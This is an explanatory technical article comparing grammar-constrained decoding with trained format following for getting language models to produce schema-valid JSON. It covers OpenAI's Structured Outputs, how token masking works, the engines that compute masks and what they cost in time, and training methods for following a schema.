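# Grammar-constrained decoding and trained format following: what each guarantees about a language model's output

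## What are the two ways to make a language model keep to a format?

A language model is a program that continues text, and it does not have to follow any particular format. Developers who need a specific format, usually because another program will read the answer, can get it in two ways. In trained format following, the developer trains the model until it nearly always keeps to the format a user requests. Grammar-constrained decoding changes the decoder, the part of the software that picks each next piece of text, so that it cannot pick a piece that would break the format.

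OpenAI used both methods on one model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), it first trained the model on complicated schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the format an answer must have. The trained model scored 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark. OpenAI judged that too low for dependable applications, so it added constrained decoding, and the score rose to 100%.

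OpenAI has not published the benchmark, so nobody outside the company can check how hard its schemas are. When OpenAI presented the result that October, the developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog* that he was "not sure what that's measuring". A third figure, "less than 40 percent", is often quoted with these two. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Structured Outputs and announces DevDay events*, for example, puts it next to the 100%. That figure is for gpt-4-0613, a model from June 2023, and doesn't show how gpt-4o-2024-08-06 performs without enforcement.

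Coconote's *Innovative Structured Outputs in OpenAI API*, a machine transcript of the conference talk, gives the intermediate scores. The original GPT-4 scored about 36%. The new model scored about 85% when the schema was only in its instructions, 93% with the response format that OpenAI had trained it to use, and 100% with constrained decoding added. If all these scores come from one benchmark, as the matching figures suggest, better models and better training account for most of the improvement, and constrained decoding accounts for the last seven points.

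OpenAI used training as well as the constrained decoder. Atty Eleti, one of the two speakers, recalled that when older models were forced to write JSON they were unlikely to produce on their own, they sometimes produced newlines until they hit the length limit.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, such as "the" and "struct" in OpenAI's example. It starts from a prompt, which holds the user's request and often the developer's instructions, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder chooses one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the answer is complete, and the decoder normally doesn't go back to change a token it has chosen.

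A decoder can sample each token at random according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.01 comes up about once in a hundred draws. It can also choose greedily, always taking the most probable token. Greedy choice removes the randomness but does not ensure a well-formed answer, since the most probable token can itself break the format.

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues a prompt in whatever way is likely. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses. In this stage, called instruction tuning, the model learns to answer in JSON when the prompt asks for JSON. The training makes an opening brace very likely and a chatty preamble very unlikely, but the probability of a preamble stays above zero.

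One wrong token can break the format of a whole answer, so longer answers are more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the format. The chance of at least one such token in a 7,500-token answer is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^7500, or about 7%.

### JSON, and the programs that read it

JSON is a plain-text notation for data, and programs use it very widely to exchange information. A JSON object is a set of named fields between braces. JSON Schema is a standard language for stating which fields, types and values a JSON document must have. OpenAI's announcement contains a very small example:

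```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "value": { "type": "number" } },
  "required": ["value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema requires an object with one field, named `value`, that holds a number, and it forbids any other field. An output is valid if it conforms to the schema:

```
{"value": 42}
```

The following output is invalid, because it has a truth value where the schema requires a number:

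```
{"value": true}
```

The invalid output is still well-formed JSON. A program could parse it and would have a problem only later, when it tried to do arithmetic with the result. If the text had a stray comma before the closing brace, it would not be JSON, and a strict parser would reject it at once.

A human reader ignores such slips. But Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark of constrained-decoding tools, that in applications such as data extraction and tool use, the output often goes to another machine. The OpenAI speakers gave the example of an assistant that turns "play the Beatles" into a command for a music service, which needs a JSON object containing the command's name and the artist. They said the model too often began with a sentence announcing the JSON, so developers ended up writing code to extract the object from the surrounding text.

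Failures also accumulate when one request sets off several steps. In the talk, a recruiting assistant looked up two interviewers' calendars, booked the interviews and then emailed the candidates. The speakers noted that if one step in a hundred fails, a three-step workflow fails about 3% of the time. If a score of 93% carried over to such a workflow, each step would fail 7% of the time and the whole workflow about 20% of the time.

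### Four arrangements

The simplest way is to describe the format in the prompt and rely on trained format following. Function calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, worked in much the same way. The developer described a function and its arguments in JSON Schema, and the model generated arguments to fit. According to Latent Space (2024), a podcast for AI engineers, those arguments often failed to match the schema.

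In November 2023 OpenAI added JSON mode, which ensures well-formed JSON. This prevents syntax errors such as stray commas, but the output can still have a missing field, an invented field or a value of the wrong type. Accounts differ on whether well-formed JSON is guaranteed. In *Structured Outputs*, its current guide for developers, OpenAI promises JSON that parses, apart from some edge cases. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the August 2024 release, Willison listed JSON mode among the features that usually worked but carried no guarantee.

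In August 2024, OpenAI released Structured Outputs, which uses grammar-constrained decoding to enforce a full schema, including field names, types and permitted values. Google released a counterpart for its Gemini models a month later. OpenAI left enforcement off by default. The reasons Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave, in an explanation Willison reproduced, included the delay while the system processes a new schema and its lack of support for parts of JSON Schema. Two years later, OpenAI recommends enforcement over JSON mode wherever a model supports it.

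In validate and retry, the model generates its output without constraints on decoding, and a validator then checks the result against the schema. If the check fails, the program sends another request. Modular's *Structured outputs*, a vendor's handbook page, describes a version in which the new request includes details of what went wrong. The method works with almost any model, but each retry requires another call, and the program can run out of attempts without getting a valid output.

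How much retrying helps depends on why the output failed. If each attempt failed independently 7% of the time, three attempts in a row would fail about once in 3,000 requests. But repeating the same request doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Such repeated mistakes do occur. AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026) compares three of the four arrangements on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to extract data from 28 US National Science Foundation award notices into a schema with 41 fields, 12 of them required. The testers ran each document five times per setting, with the same prompt and input text throughout.

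| Setting | Completed outputs | Valid | Valid, ignoring extra top-level fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 140 of 140 | 0% | 55.7% |
| JSON mode | 140 of 140 | 0% | 57.1% |
| Full schema enforced | 138 of 140 | 100% of completed | 100% of completed |

JSON mode made no difference because the model already wrote well-formed JSON every time. The model's error was in a field name: it wrote `total_intended_award_amount` instead of the schema's `total_intended_amount` in 138 of the 140 JSON-mode outputs. Enforcement eliminated that error, and the two runs that did not complete had hit the output length limit.

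The 0% comes from a self-published test of one model on one task, so it can't be generalized to other trained models. AI4RA also concedes that a prompt spelling out the exact field names would have closed part of the gap. The test does show that a model can always produce valid JSON yet never match a particular schema.

### A low failure rate and a guarantee

OpenAI's 93% and AI4RA's 0% were both measured by running a model on a chosen set of schemas and counting the results. Each rate describes that model on that set, and it can change a great deal with a different set.

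Geng and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, with unconstrained greedy decoding and two worked examples in each prompt. The share of valid outputs varied widely between sets of schemas. It was 90% for a set of function-call schemas, but for schemas from public code repositories it was 65% with 10 to 30 fields and 13% with 100 to 500. Outputs that took longer than 40 seconds counted as failures, which may have lowered the figure for the largest schemas. A larger model alone does not solve the problem. gpt-oss-120b has about a hundred times as many parameters, but without enforcement none of its outputs matched AI4RA's schema.

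Without other evidence, a perfect test score only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a test of n independent outputs finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For AI4RA's 138 completed outputs, that limit is about 2%, but the real uncertainty is larger because five runs on the same document are not independent. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this limit for its 100% score, because the company has not published the number of test cases.

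A guarantee is a property that every output has, as long as stated conditions are met, because of how the output is produced. In grammar-constrained decoding, the decoder works out at each step which tokens could still lead to an allowed output. It lists these tokens in a mask and gives all others probability zero, so an invalid token is impossible to draw, however long the answer or unfamiliar the schema. OpenAI's guarantee does not cover refusals, outputs that stop early, or schemas outside the subset it supports. Where the guarantee does apply, a single invalid output in testing would reveal a fault in the tool, but the guarantee rests on the decoding method, not on how many outputs pass the test.

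Some providers offer both methods. Groq, a company that runs models for developers, describes a best-effort mode and a strict mode in its *Structured Outputs* documentation. It promises that output will always match the schema only in strict mode, which uses constrained decoding. A developer who tried both modes on a few dozen easy schemas might see no difference.

Validating each output and retrying on failure falls somewhere between the two. A sound validator guarantees that no invalid output gets through, but whether a valid one arrives depends on how often the model follows the format.

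### Valid and correct

Everything so far concerns form. An output is valid if it conforms to the required format or schema, regardless of its content, and correct if its content is right. Under the schema above, if the answer to a sum is 42, `{"value": 41}` is valid but incorrect, while the sentence "The answer is 42" is correct but invalid. OpenAI warns in its announcement that the model can still get a step of an equation wrong inside a valid JSON object.

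One demonstration in Coconote's transcript shows how the two can interact. Michelle Pokrass, the other speaker, asked an assistant for all orders shipped on September 1 or later. Without enforcement, the model wrote a query with the operator "greater than or equal to" and the date September 1. The logic was right, but the database software did not support that operator, so the query would have crashed the application. With enforcement on, the model could use only the operators in the schema, and it instead wrote a query for orders shipped after August 31.

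That query is valid, and it is correct if the database stores whole dates. If the database stores times too and treats "August 31" as midnight at the start of that day, the query also returns orders that went out during August 31, and no check against the schema would catch the mistake.

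## How does grammar-constrained decoding make malformed output impossible?

Grammar-constrained decoding enforces the grammar entirely through the mask. It doesn't change the model's parameters or the scores the model computes, so it works with any model whose token scores the decoder can read and change.

### The masking loop

Before generation starts, a program usually called a grammar engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are allowed. For the earlier schema with a single numeric field named `value`, a simplified grammar looks like this:

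```
answer    →  '{"value":' number '}'
number    →  digits fraction  |  '-' digits fraction
fraction  →  '.' digits  |  nothing
digits    →  digit  |  digit digits
digit     →  '0' | '1' | ... | '9'
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. Starting from `answer`, one replaces each name by one of its alternatives until only characters are left. All the texts that can come out of this make up the grammar's language. (The simplified rules ignore spaces, exponents and JSON's ban on leading zeros.)

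The engine and the decoder then go through the same steps for every token:

1. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine, which keeps track of where the text so far stands in the grammar, works out the mask.
3. The decoder sets the score of every token outside the mask to minus infinity, which becomes a probability of zero when it converts scores to probabilities.
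4. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens.
5. The engine advances its position in the grammar by that token. If the token was the end token, with which a model marks the end of its answer, generation stops.

Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v at this point, and let m(v) be 1 if v is in the mask and 0 if it isn't. The decoder samples from the masked distribution

p′(v) = m(v) · p(v) / Σ m(u) · p(u)

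where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The denominator is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, point out, masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens, so a token that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely. This is true of a single step. Over a whole answer, masking can distort the model's probabilities, which a later section takes up.

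### One output, token by token

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 15 tokens: `Sure`, `{`, `{"`, `"`, `val`, `ue`, `:`, `":`, `-`, `4`, `42`, `.`, `true`, `}` and the end token. With the grammar above, one run could go as follows.

| Text so far | Tokens in the mask | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `val` | `val` |
| `{"val` | `ue` | `ue` |
| `{"value` | `"` and `":` | `":` |
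| `{"value":` | `-`, `4` and `42` | `42` |
| `{"value":42` | `4`, `42`, `.` and `}` | `}` |
| `{"value":42}` | end token | end token |

Suppose that at the first step the model gives `Sure` a probability of 0.60, `{"` 0.30 and `{` 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other tokens. Without a mask, the answer would most likely open with a chatty sentence. The mask leaves only `{"` and `{`, which together have a probability of 0.36. Dividing each by 0.36 raises `{"` to about 0.83 and `{` to about 0.17.

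The mask has to change as the text grows. In OpenAI's example, which uses the same schema, an opening brace is valid at the start but not after `{"val`. At that point the toy mask allows only the token `ue`, which gets probability 1 however low its probability was before masking.

At the fifth step, a model might put the number in quotation marks. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) saw two small models do this when extracting prices from a receipt. They wrote `"4.98"`, a string, where the schema required a number. Suppose the toy model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.55, `42` 0.36, `4` 0.03, `-` 0.01 and the other tokens 0.05 together. The three allowed tokens add up to 0.40, so after masking `42` has probability 0.9, `4` has 0.075 and `-` has 0.025. The quotation mark now has probability 0, and `42` is still twelve times as likely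 as `4`.

After `42`, the decoder can add digits, a decimal point or the closing brace, but it cannot stop, because the object is still open. If it had sampled the decimal point, the next mask would have allowed only `4` and `42`, because a JSON number can't end in a decimal point.

### Why every completed output is valid

The guarantee depends on an exact definition of the mask, which *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives in two parts. An ordinary token is in the mask if and only if some further text could follow it and make the whole a complete allowed output. The end token is in the mask if and only if the text so far is already a complete allowed output.

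The rest follows by induction. A text is completable if it is already an allowed output or can be continued into one. The empty text is completable, provided the grammar allows any output at all. If a completable text is already an allowed output, the end token is in the mask. Otherwise, some continuation would make it one, and the first token of that continuation is in the mask. The decoder therefore always has a token to draw. Any ordinary token it draws keeps the text completable, because an ordinary token is in the mask only if it does so. The decoder can draw the end token only when the text is an allowed output, so every output that finishes with the end token is valid.

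This argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds even for an untrained model. It does require a vocabulary that can spell every continuation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a vocabulary, under which any string can be written as a sequence of tokens. If the toy vocabulary had no separate `:` token, a decoder that sampled `"` after `{"value` would be stuck, because the grammar requires a colon next and no token could supply it.

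The mask must also exclude any token after which the text could no longer be completed, even if the token breaks no rule so far. For example, a schema might allow either a number or a string, but require the string to have at least five characters and at most three. An opening quotation mark breaks no rule, but nothing valid can follow it, so a correct mask excludes it from the start. According to Li and colleagues, engines commonly assume that a continuation exists if the parser has accepted the text so far, rather than searching for one each time. Some engines make that assumption safe by deleting rules that can never lead to a finished text when they prepare the grammar.

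The proof covers only completed outputs. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that with an exact engine, any completed string belongs to the grammar's language, but nothing ensures that generation ends or that the content is right. In the toy example, the decoder could keep drawing `42` until it reached the length limit, leaving a very long number in an object that never closes. The proof also assumes that the grammar is equivalent to the schema and that the engine computes the mask correctly. A later section covers how often real tools fall short of these assumptions.

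### Finite-state machines and context-free grammars

To compute a mask, an engine must store some information about the text so far. The `value` schema requires so little that a finite-state machine is enough. This machine has a fixed set of states, including a start state and some accepting states. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and character. The machine accepts a text if reading it leads from the start state to an accepting state. Regular expressions, a compact notation programmers use to search for text patterns, describe exactly the sets of texts that finite-state machines can accept.

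*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives an example with a regular expression for decimal numbers and a vocabulary consisting of five tokens, `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask excludes only `A`. If the decoder draws `.2`, the machine moves to a state where the decimal point has already occurred, so only `42` and `1` are allowed next. If it draws `1` instead, a point or more digits can still follow, so the mask still excludes only `A`. The engine never needs to reread the text because the current state holds all the relevant information about it.

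For a finite-state machine, it is also easy to check whether a partial output can still be completed. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the valid tokens in a given state as those that lead to a live state, meaning one from which the machine can still reach an accepting state. A program can find all the live states in advance.

Finite-state machines fail when a schema refers to itself. OpenAI's example is a user interface schema in which every component has a list of children that are also components. Components can nest to any depth, and the output must close every bracket it opens.

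No finite-state machine can check this. If a machine with 1,000 states reads 1,001 opening brackets in a row, there are more brackets than states, so it must be in the same state after two different numbers of brackets, say 300 and 700. From that state, it behaves the same way in both cases. If it accepts 300 closing brackets after 300 opening ones, it also accepts 300 closing brackets after 700 opening ones, which leaves 400 brackets open.

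A context-free grammar can describe such nesting, because its rules may refer to themselves, directly or through each other:

```
component  →  '{"children":[' list ']}'
list       →  nothing  |  items
items      →  component  |  component ',' items
```

To follow these rules, an engine needs a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. In Dong and colleagues' version, each rule has its own small machine. When one rule refers to another, the automaton puts its return position on top of the stack and starts on the new rule. When it finishes that rule, it removes the top entry and resumes at that position. The stack can grow without limit, so the automaton can track nesting of any depth.

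A developer limited to finite-state machines can set a maximum nesting depth and copy the states for each level. This is enough for many schemas, and OpenAI acknowledges that the difference doesn't matter for one as simple as `value`. But a pushdown automaton has infinitely many possible stacks, so an engine can't compute a mask for each one before generation starts, as it can for the states of a finite-state machine.

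### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A grammar describes characters, but a model generates tokens, which are chosen for how often they occur in text, without regard to any grammar. One token can therefore span two parts of the grammar. The toy token `":` ends a field name and supplies the colon after it. Willard and Louf give a Python example, the token `oo(`, which finishes the function name `foo` and opens its parameter list. After `def f`, an ordinary parser would take `f` as the whole name, but a grammar engine has to allow for either more of the name or an opening parenthesis.

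The hardest tokens to check are those that close several structures at once. The token `}]}` is valid only if the text is inside an object, that object is inside an array, and that array is inside another object, with each of them ready to close. The engine can't determine this from its current position in the grammar alone, so it has to check several levels down the stack.

Some tokens contain only part of a character, because computers store many characters, such as emoji, as several bytes. Dong and colleagues therefore built XGrammar's automaton to read bytes. In the stack-classification paper, Li and colleagues reused a component that requires each character to fit within one token, so their engine rejected a few correct texts.

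Engines that take shortcuts with such tokens can lose the guarantee. According to Dong and colleagues, Willard and Louf's software library, Outlines, checked only the most recent grammar symbol when it handled full grammars, so it could misjudge tokens that span several symbols. Li and colleagues report that another engine, SynCode, checks only the first two symbols in each token, which makes it faster but lets some invalid tokens through.

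The safe method is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 3's has about 262,000. Dong and colleagues timed this method with the general JSON grammar and Llama's vocabulary, and each mask took 65.8 milliseconds. That is roughly ten times as long as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to produce a token in their serving tests, which was about 6 milliseconds.

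### How engines compute the mask quickly

Willard and Louf moved the work of checking tokens to before generation. Their method runs each token in the vocabulary through the finite-state machine, character by character, starting from every state that can read its first character. If the machine can read the whole token, the program lists that token under the starting state in an index. During generation, the engine gets the mask by looking up the current state. The average lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. The method also handles tokens that straddle a boundary in the pattern, since the machine can read across it. The index still has to be built for each new schema, which takes time.

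XGrammar applies this idea to pushdown automata. Dong and colleagues found that the top of the stack is enough to determine whether nearly all tokens are valid. Inside a string, for example, ordinary letters are always valid, whatever surrounds the string. XGrammar computes and stores these cases in advance. During generation, it checks only the tokens that run past the end of the current rule, because their validity depends on what is deeper in the stack. For the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary, that was 1,134 tokens out of about 128,000. By also computing which text can follow each rule, XGrammar ruled out most of these in advance, leaving 120 to check during generation.

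Storing the masks cut the time per mask from 38.3 milliseconds to 0.154, and all the improvements together cut it to 0.018. XGrammar also avoids much of the remaining delay by computing the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, which is possible because the mask depends only on the tokens already drawn.

Guidance, another open-source library, prepares almost nothing in advance and instead makes each check fast. Guidance AI, the project behind it, describes two of the main techniques in its engine, LLGuidance. A fast first stage groups characters into units such as strings and numbers, so the full parser runs in only 0.1 to 1% of token checks. The engine also arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If `tr` is impossible at some point, the engine drops `true`, `tree` and `trust` together. IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*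 reports a time of about 0.05 milliseconds per mask for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with no significant start-up time.

LLGuidance's full parser uses a method that Jay Earley published in 1970, which can handle any context-free grammar. For each position in the text, it keeps a list of partly matched rules, with a dot in each rule to mark how far the match has got. For example, with the rules S → A B, A → a and B → b, and the text "ab", the parser begins with the dot before A in the first rule. It predicts that A must come next and adds the rule for A. It then scans the letter "a", which moves the dot to the end of that rule. This completes A, so the parser returns to the first rule and moves the dot past A. It does the same for B, which brings the dot to the end of the first rule and makes the text a complete S. If a text can be read in several ways, the parser keeps the partial matches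 for all of them.

These lists grow with the output. In the worst case, according to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), checking the whole vocabulary this way takes time proportional to the vocabulary size multiplied by the cube of the text length. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, observed that many entries are no longer needed. For instance, once a JSON field is finished, the rest of the parse doesn't use the steps by which the parser recognised it. Their engine, Formatron, tracks dependencies between entries and deletes those that no current match can reach.

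Without pruning, Formatron's throughput fell by between 17% and 41%, depending on the model and the number of runs. Peak memory use, which pruning was also meant to reduce, differed by only about 1%. The speedup probably comes from caching. After pruning, different texts often leave the parser in the same state, so Formatron can reuse a mask it has already computed.

Tool-using agents created a new problem for engines that prepare everything in advance, because each request may offer the model a different set of tools, each with its own schema. The combined grammar is therefore new almost every time. *XGrammar-2* (Li et al., 2026) simulated this with 100 requests, each offering 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar came up twice, but 95.6% of the grammars' parts did.

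XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and computes many of them only when generation first needs them. On function-calling data, it took about 10 milliseconds to prepare a grammar, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. On the JSONSchemaBench schemas, postponing this work cut preparation from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but made each mask about sixteen times slower. Reusing parts and compressing repeated structures then cut preparation to 5.4 milliseconds and the time per mask to 0.13 milliseconds, compared with 0.05 milliseconds per mask when everything was prepared first.

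XGrammar-2 can also switch constraints on and off within one answer. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that opens a function call, and the engine then enforces that function's schema until the call is complete. The guarantee covers the arguments of a call, but it doesn't ensure that the model makes one.

Stack classification, from August 2026, removes the checks during generation. Li and colleagues proved that, for any given token, a finite-state machine can recognise the stacks on which that token is valid. They combine the machines for all tokens into one. During generation, this machine reads the stack once and returns the complete mask. The method works only for deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has two options open at once, but they note that most programming languages and JSON schemas can be written as such grammars.

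### What constrained decoding costs in time

An engine can add delay once per schema, while it prepares the grammar, and again at every token. Geng and colleagues measured both delays in early 2025, running Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 graphics processor with one request at a time. The table gives their medians for GlaiveAI, a set of function-call schemas. The model ran on llama.cpp, an open-source program that also has its own grammar engine.

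| Engine | Preparing the grammar (s) | Time to first token (s) | Time per later token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 15.4 |
| Guidance | 0.00 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 | 0.20 | 30.0 |
| Outlines | 3.48 | 3.65 | 30.3 |

Across the five sets of schemas reported for this setup, the median preparation time ranged from 3.5 to 8 seconds for Outlines and was at most 0.01 seconds for Guidance.

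With Guidance, the model produced tokens more than twice as fast as it did with no constraint. When the mask holds only one token, as it did at several steps in the worked example, Guidance appends the forced text directly instead of waiting for the model to generate it. Function calls contain a lot of forced text, such as field names and punctuation. Guidance started 0.14 seconds later than the unconstrained model but saved 9 milliseconds per token, so it caught up after about 16 tokens. An output that is mostly free text would gain much less.

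XGrammar could not run on llama.cpp, so Geng and colleagues compared it with Guidance on other software. XGrammar took 66.8 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 36.9. Their paper does not report an unconstrained run on that software, so these figures don't show how much of the time XGrammar added.

In more recent tests, the faster engines slowed generation very little. In September 2026 Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. XGrammar prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. It lowered throughput by 1.6 to 3.7% on four of the models and raised it by 8% on the fifth. Chavan attributes the speed-up to variation between single runs, and if runs vary that much, the small losses may also be noise. Outlines still took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare a schema, with a maximum of 19.5, and lowered throughput by 9 to 13% on four of the five models. In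 Li and colleagues' tests of XGrammar-2, the difference from unconstrained generation was at most 6%.

Timings for the same engine vary enormously between papers. Dong and colleagues report less than 0.04 milliseconds per mask for XGrammar on JSON schemas. The stack-classification paper reports 26 milliseconds for XGrammar with Llama 3's vocabulary, over 600 times as much. That test used grammars converted from another format, so XGrammar may have lost its optimisations for JSON. LLGuidance took about 0.07 milliseconds in the same test, close to its developers' figure, but more than 1 millisecond in the XGrammar-2 paper's test on tool calls in Llama's format.

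Each of these papers finds its own engine the fastest overall. JSONSchemaBench is not independent either, since several of its authors work at Microsoft, whose research division developed LLGuidance. Chavan has no competing engine but did not test Guidance. The speed ranking of the leading engines is therefore uncertain. The papers agree much more closely that a good engine adds little to a model's running time.

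That is less true for very small models and for servers that process many requests together. A graphics processor can produce the next token for every request in a batch in one pass, but the engine must compute a separate mask for each request. In the stack-classification tests, LLGuidance fell further behind unconstrained decoding as batches grew, and the gap narrowed with a larger model.

Preparation time matters most when schemas are new. When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024, it said that preparation would add under 10 seconds to the first request with a typical schema and up to a minute with a complex one. Later requests would reuse the result. Stack classification is an extreme case. It computes a mask in about 0.002 milliseconds, but first needs an average of 28 to 53 seconds of preparation per JSON schema. Li and colleagues calculate that, with Llama 3's 1-billion-parameter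 model, it saves time overall compared with LLGuidance after about 25 seconds of generation with the same schema. A service that fills in one form all day reaches that point almost immediately, but an agent that gets a new set of tools with every request never does.

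## How is format following trained, and how often do trained models break the format?

Trained format following leaves the decoder alone. It works entirely through the model's parameters, which the developer adjusts before release.

### Fine-tuning on formatted examples

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, which includes the instruction tuning described earlier. For a prompt x and a good response with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the training program minimises

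loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. A term is close to zero when the model already gives the example's next token a high probability, so lowering the loss makes the good responses more probable.

Function calls make convenient training examples because each comes with a machine-readable description of the function's arguments. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 examples from three function-calling datasets, converted each tool's description into a JSON Schema, and trained the model to write an object that conforms to it. They added 12,000 examples from two more general datasets. When they left out all 62,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on their own collection of schemas, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems answered in JSON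 fell from 89% to 78%.

Fine-tuning of this kind needs a valid response for every schema. Lu and colleagues could not get enough valid responses for complicated schemas, either from automatic JSON generators or by prompting other models. The loss also treats all tokens alike, so it penalizes a missing bracket no more than an unexpected synonym of the same probability, although only the missing bracket makes the document invalid.

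### Reinforcement learning with a validator

A validator can check an output without a model answer to compare it with. Reinforcement learning makes use of this by letting the model generate its own outputs and rewarding the better ones. In Lu and colleagues' version, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same task.
2. A validator scores each response against the schema, and a second model, called a reward model, scores it as well.
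3. The training program compares each response's score with the average score of the others.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that better-than-average responses become more probable and the rest less so.

With K responses and a reward rᵢ for response i, the comparison in step 3 is the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K−1)) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other responses. Suppose there are four responses, and the validator gives 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one. If one response is valid, its advantage is 1 and each of the others has −1/3. If all four are invalid, every advantage is zero, and the validator contributes nothing to the update. With complicated schemas and an untrained model, this happens often.

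Lu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. Their validator scores each response by the share of its tokens that are correct. If the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and pads the text so that it can check the rest. Four invalid responses might score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, with advantages from +0.53 to −0.53, so the model can learn from them. They updated the model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities.

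They also trained the models to comment on the structure before writing each field. JSON doesn't allow comments, so the models wrote JSON5, an extension that does, and the validator ignored the comments.

Lu and colleagues built SchemaBench from about 40,000 public schemas, holding back 3,746 for testing and using the rest for training. It has three tasks. In the first, the model only has to produce valid output for a complex schema. In the second, it must also follow instructions in a field's description, such as encoding a phrase in base64. In the third, it must insert a string with many special characters, adding the backslashes JSON needs. The table gives the percentage of outputs that passed.

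| Model | Complex schemas | Custom formats | Escaping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 62 | 37 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 64 | 33 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 75 | 47 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 90 | 79 | 70 | 80 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between training methods is still useful. GPT-4o is a poor basis for comparison because the Llama models had trained on the same tasks, with schemas from the same collection. Of the two Llama versions, the one trained with reinforcement learning did clearly better, but it still failed on about one complex schema in ten.

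The validator's reward was probably not the main reason for that lead. In a shorter run with Llama 3.2 3B, a simple valid-or-invalid reward raised the overall score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding partial credit to that reward brought it to 35.6%, while adding the comments brought it to 44.9%. Reinforcement learning also did not always beat fine-tuning on other tasks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use, it beat fine-tuning 70% to 53% with the 8B model but lost 57% to 64% with the 3B model.

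Later work has varied the reward. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes a project that trained smaller models with custom rewards for strictly following a schema. The project used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which also scores each response against others in its group. *RL-Struct* (2025) rewards structure and content together. Its model learned the syntax quickly, and the content improved once the structure was stable.

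Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, argue that a reward for validity is a weak signal when most samples are invalid. They keep the mask on during training, so every sample is valid, and reward only the content. A frozen copy of the original model scores how probable the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output, so no labelled answers are needed. With Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, the method improved greedy constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average. The mask still guarantees validity, and training only makes the model choose better among valid outputs.

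### Why training gives no guarantee

To turn a token's score s(v) into a probability, the decoder computes

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u))

with the sum over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so training can lower an invalid token's probability but cannot remove it. A decoder that samples from all tokens will therefore draw an invalid one sooner or later.

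Developers can reduce this risk by lowering the temperature setting, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, or by sampling only from the few most probable tokens. Greedy decoding goes furthest, always choosing the most probable token. With the same model, software and prompt, it should produce the same output, so a prompt that worked in testing should work again. But a new schema or a new document to extract data from changes the prompt, and earlier tests don't show whether the most probable token will be valid for the new prompt.

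Greedy decoding also repeats failures. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The prompt asked for JSON only and forbade markdown code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark text as code. The model put a fence around its answer in all 475 first attempts.

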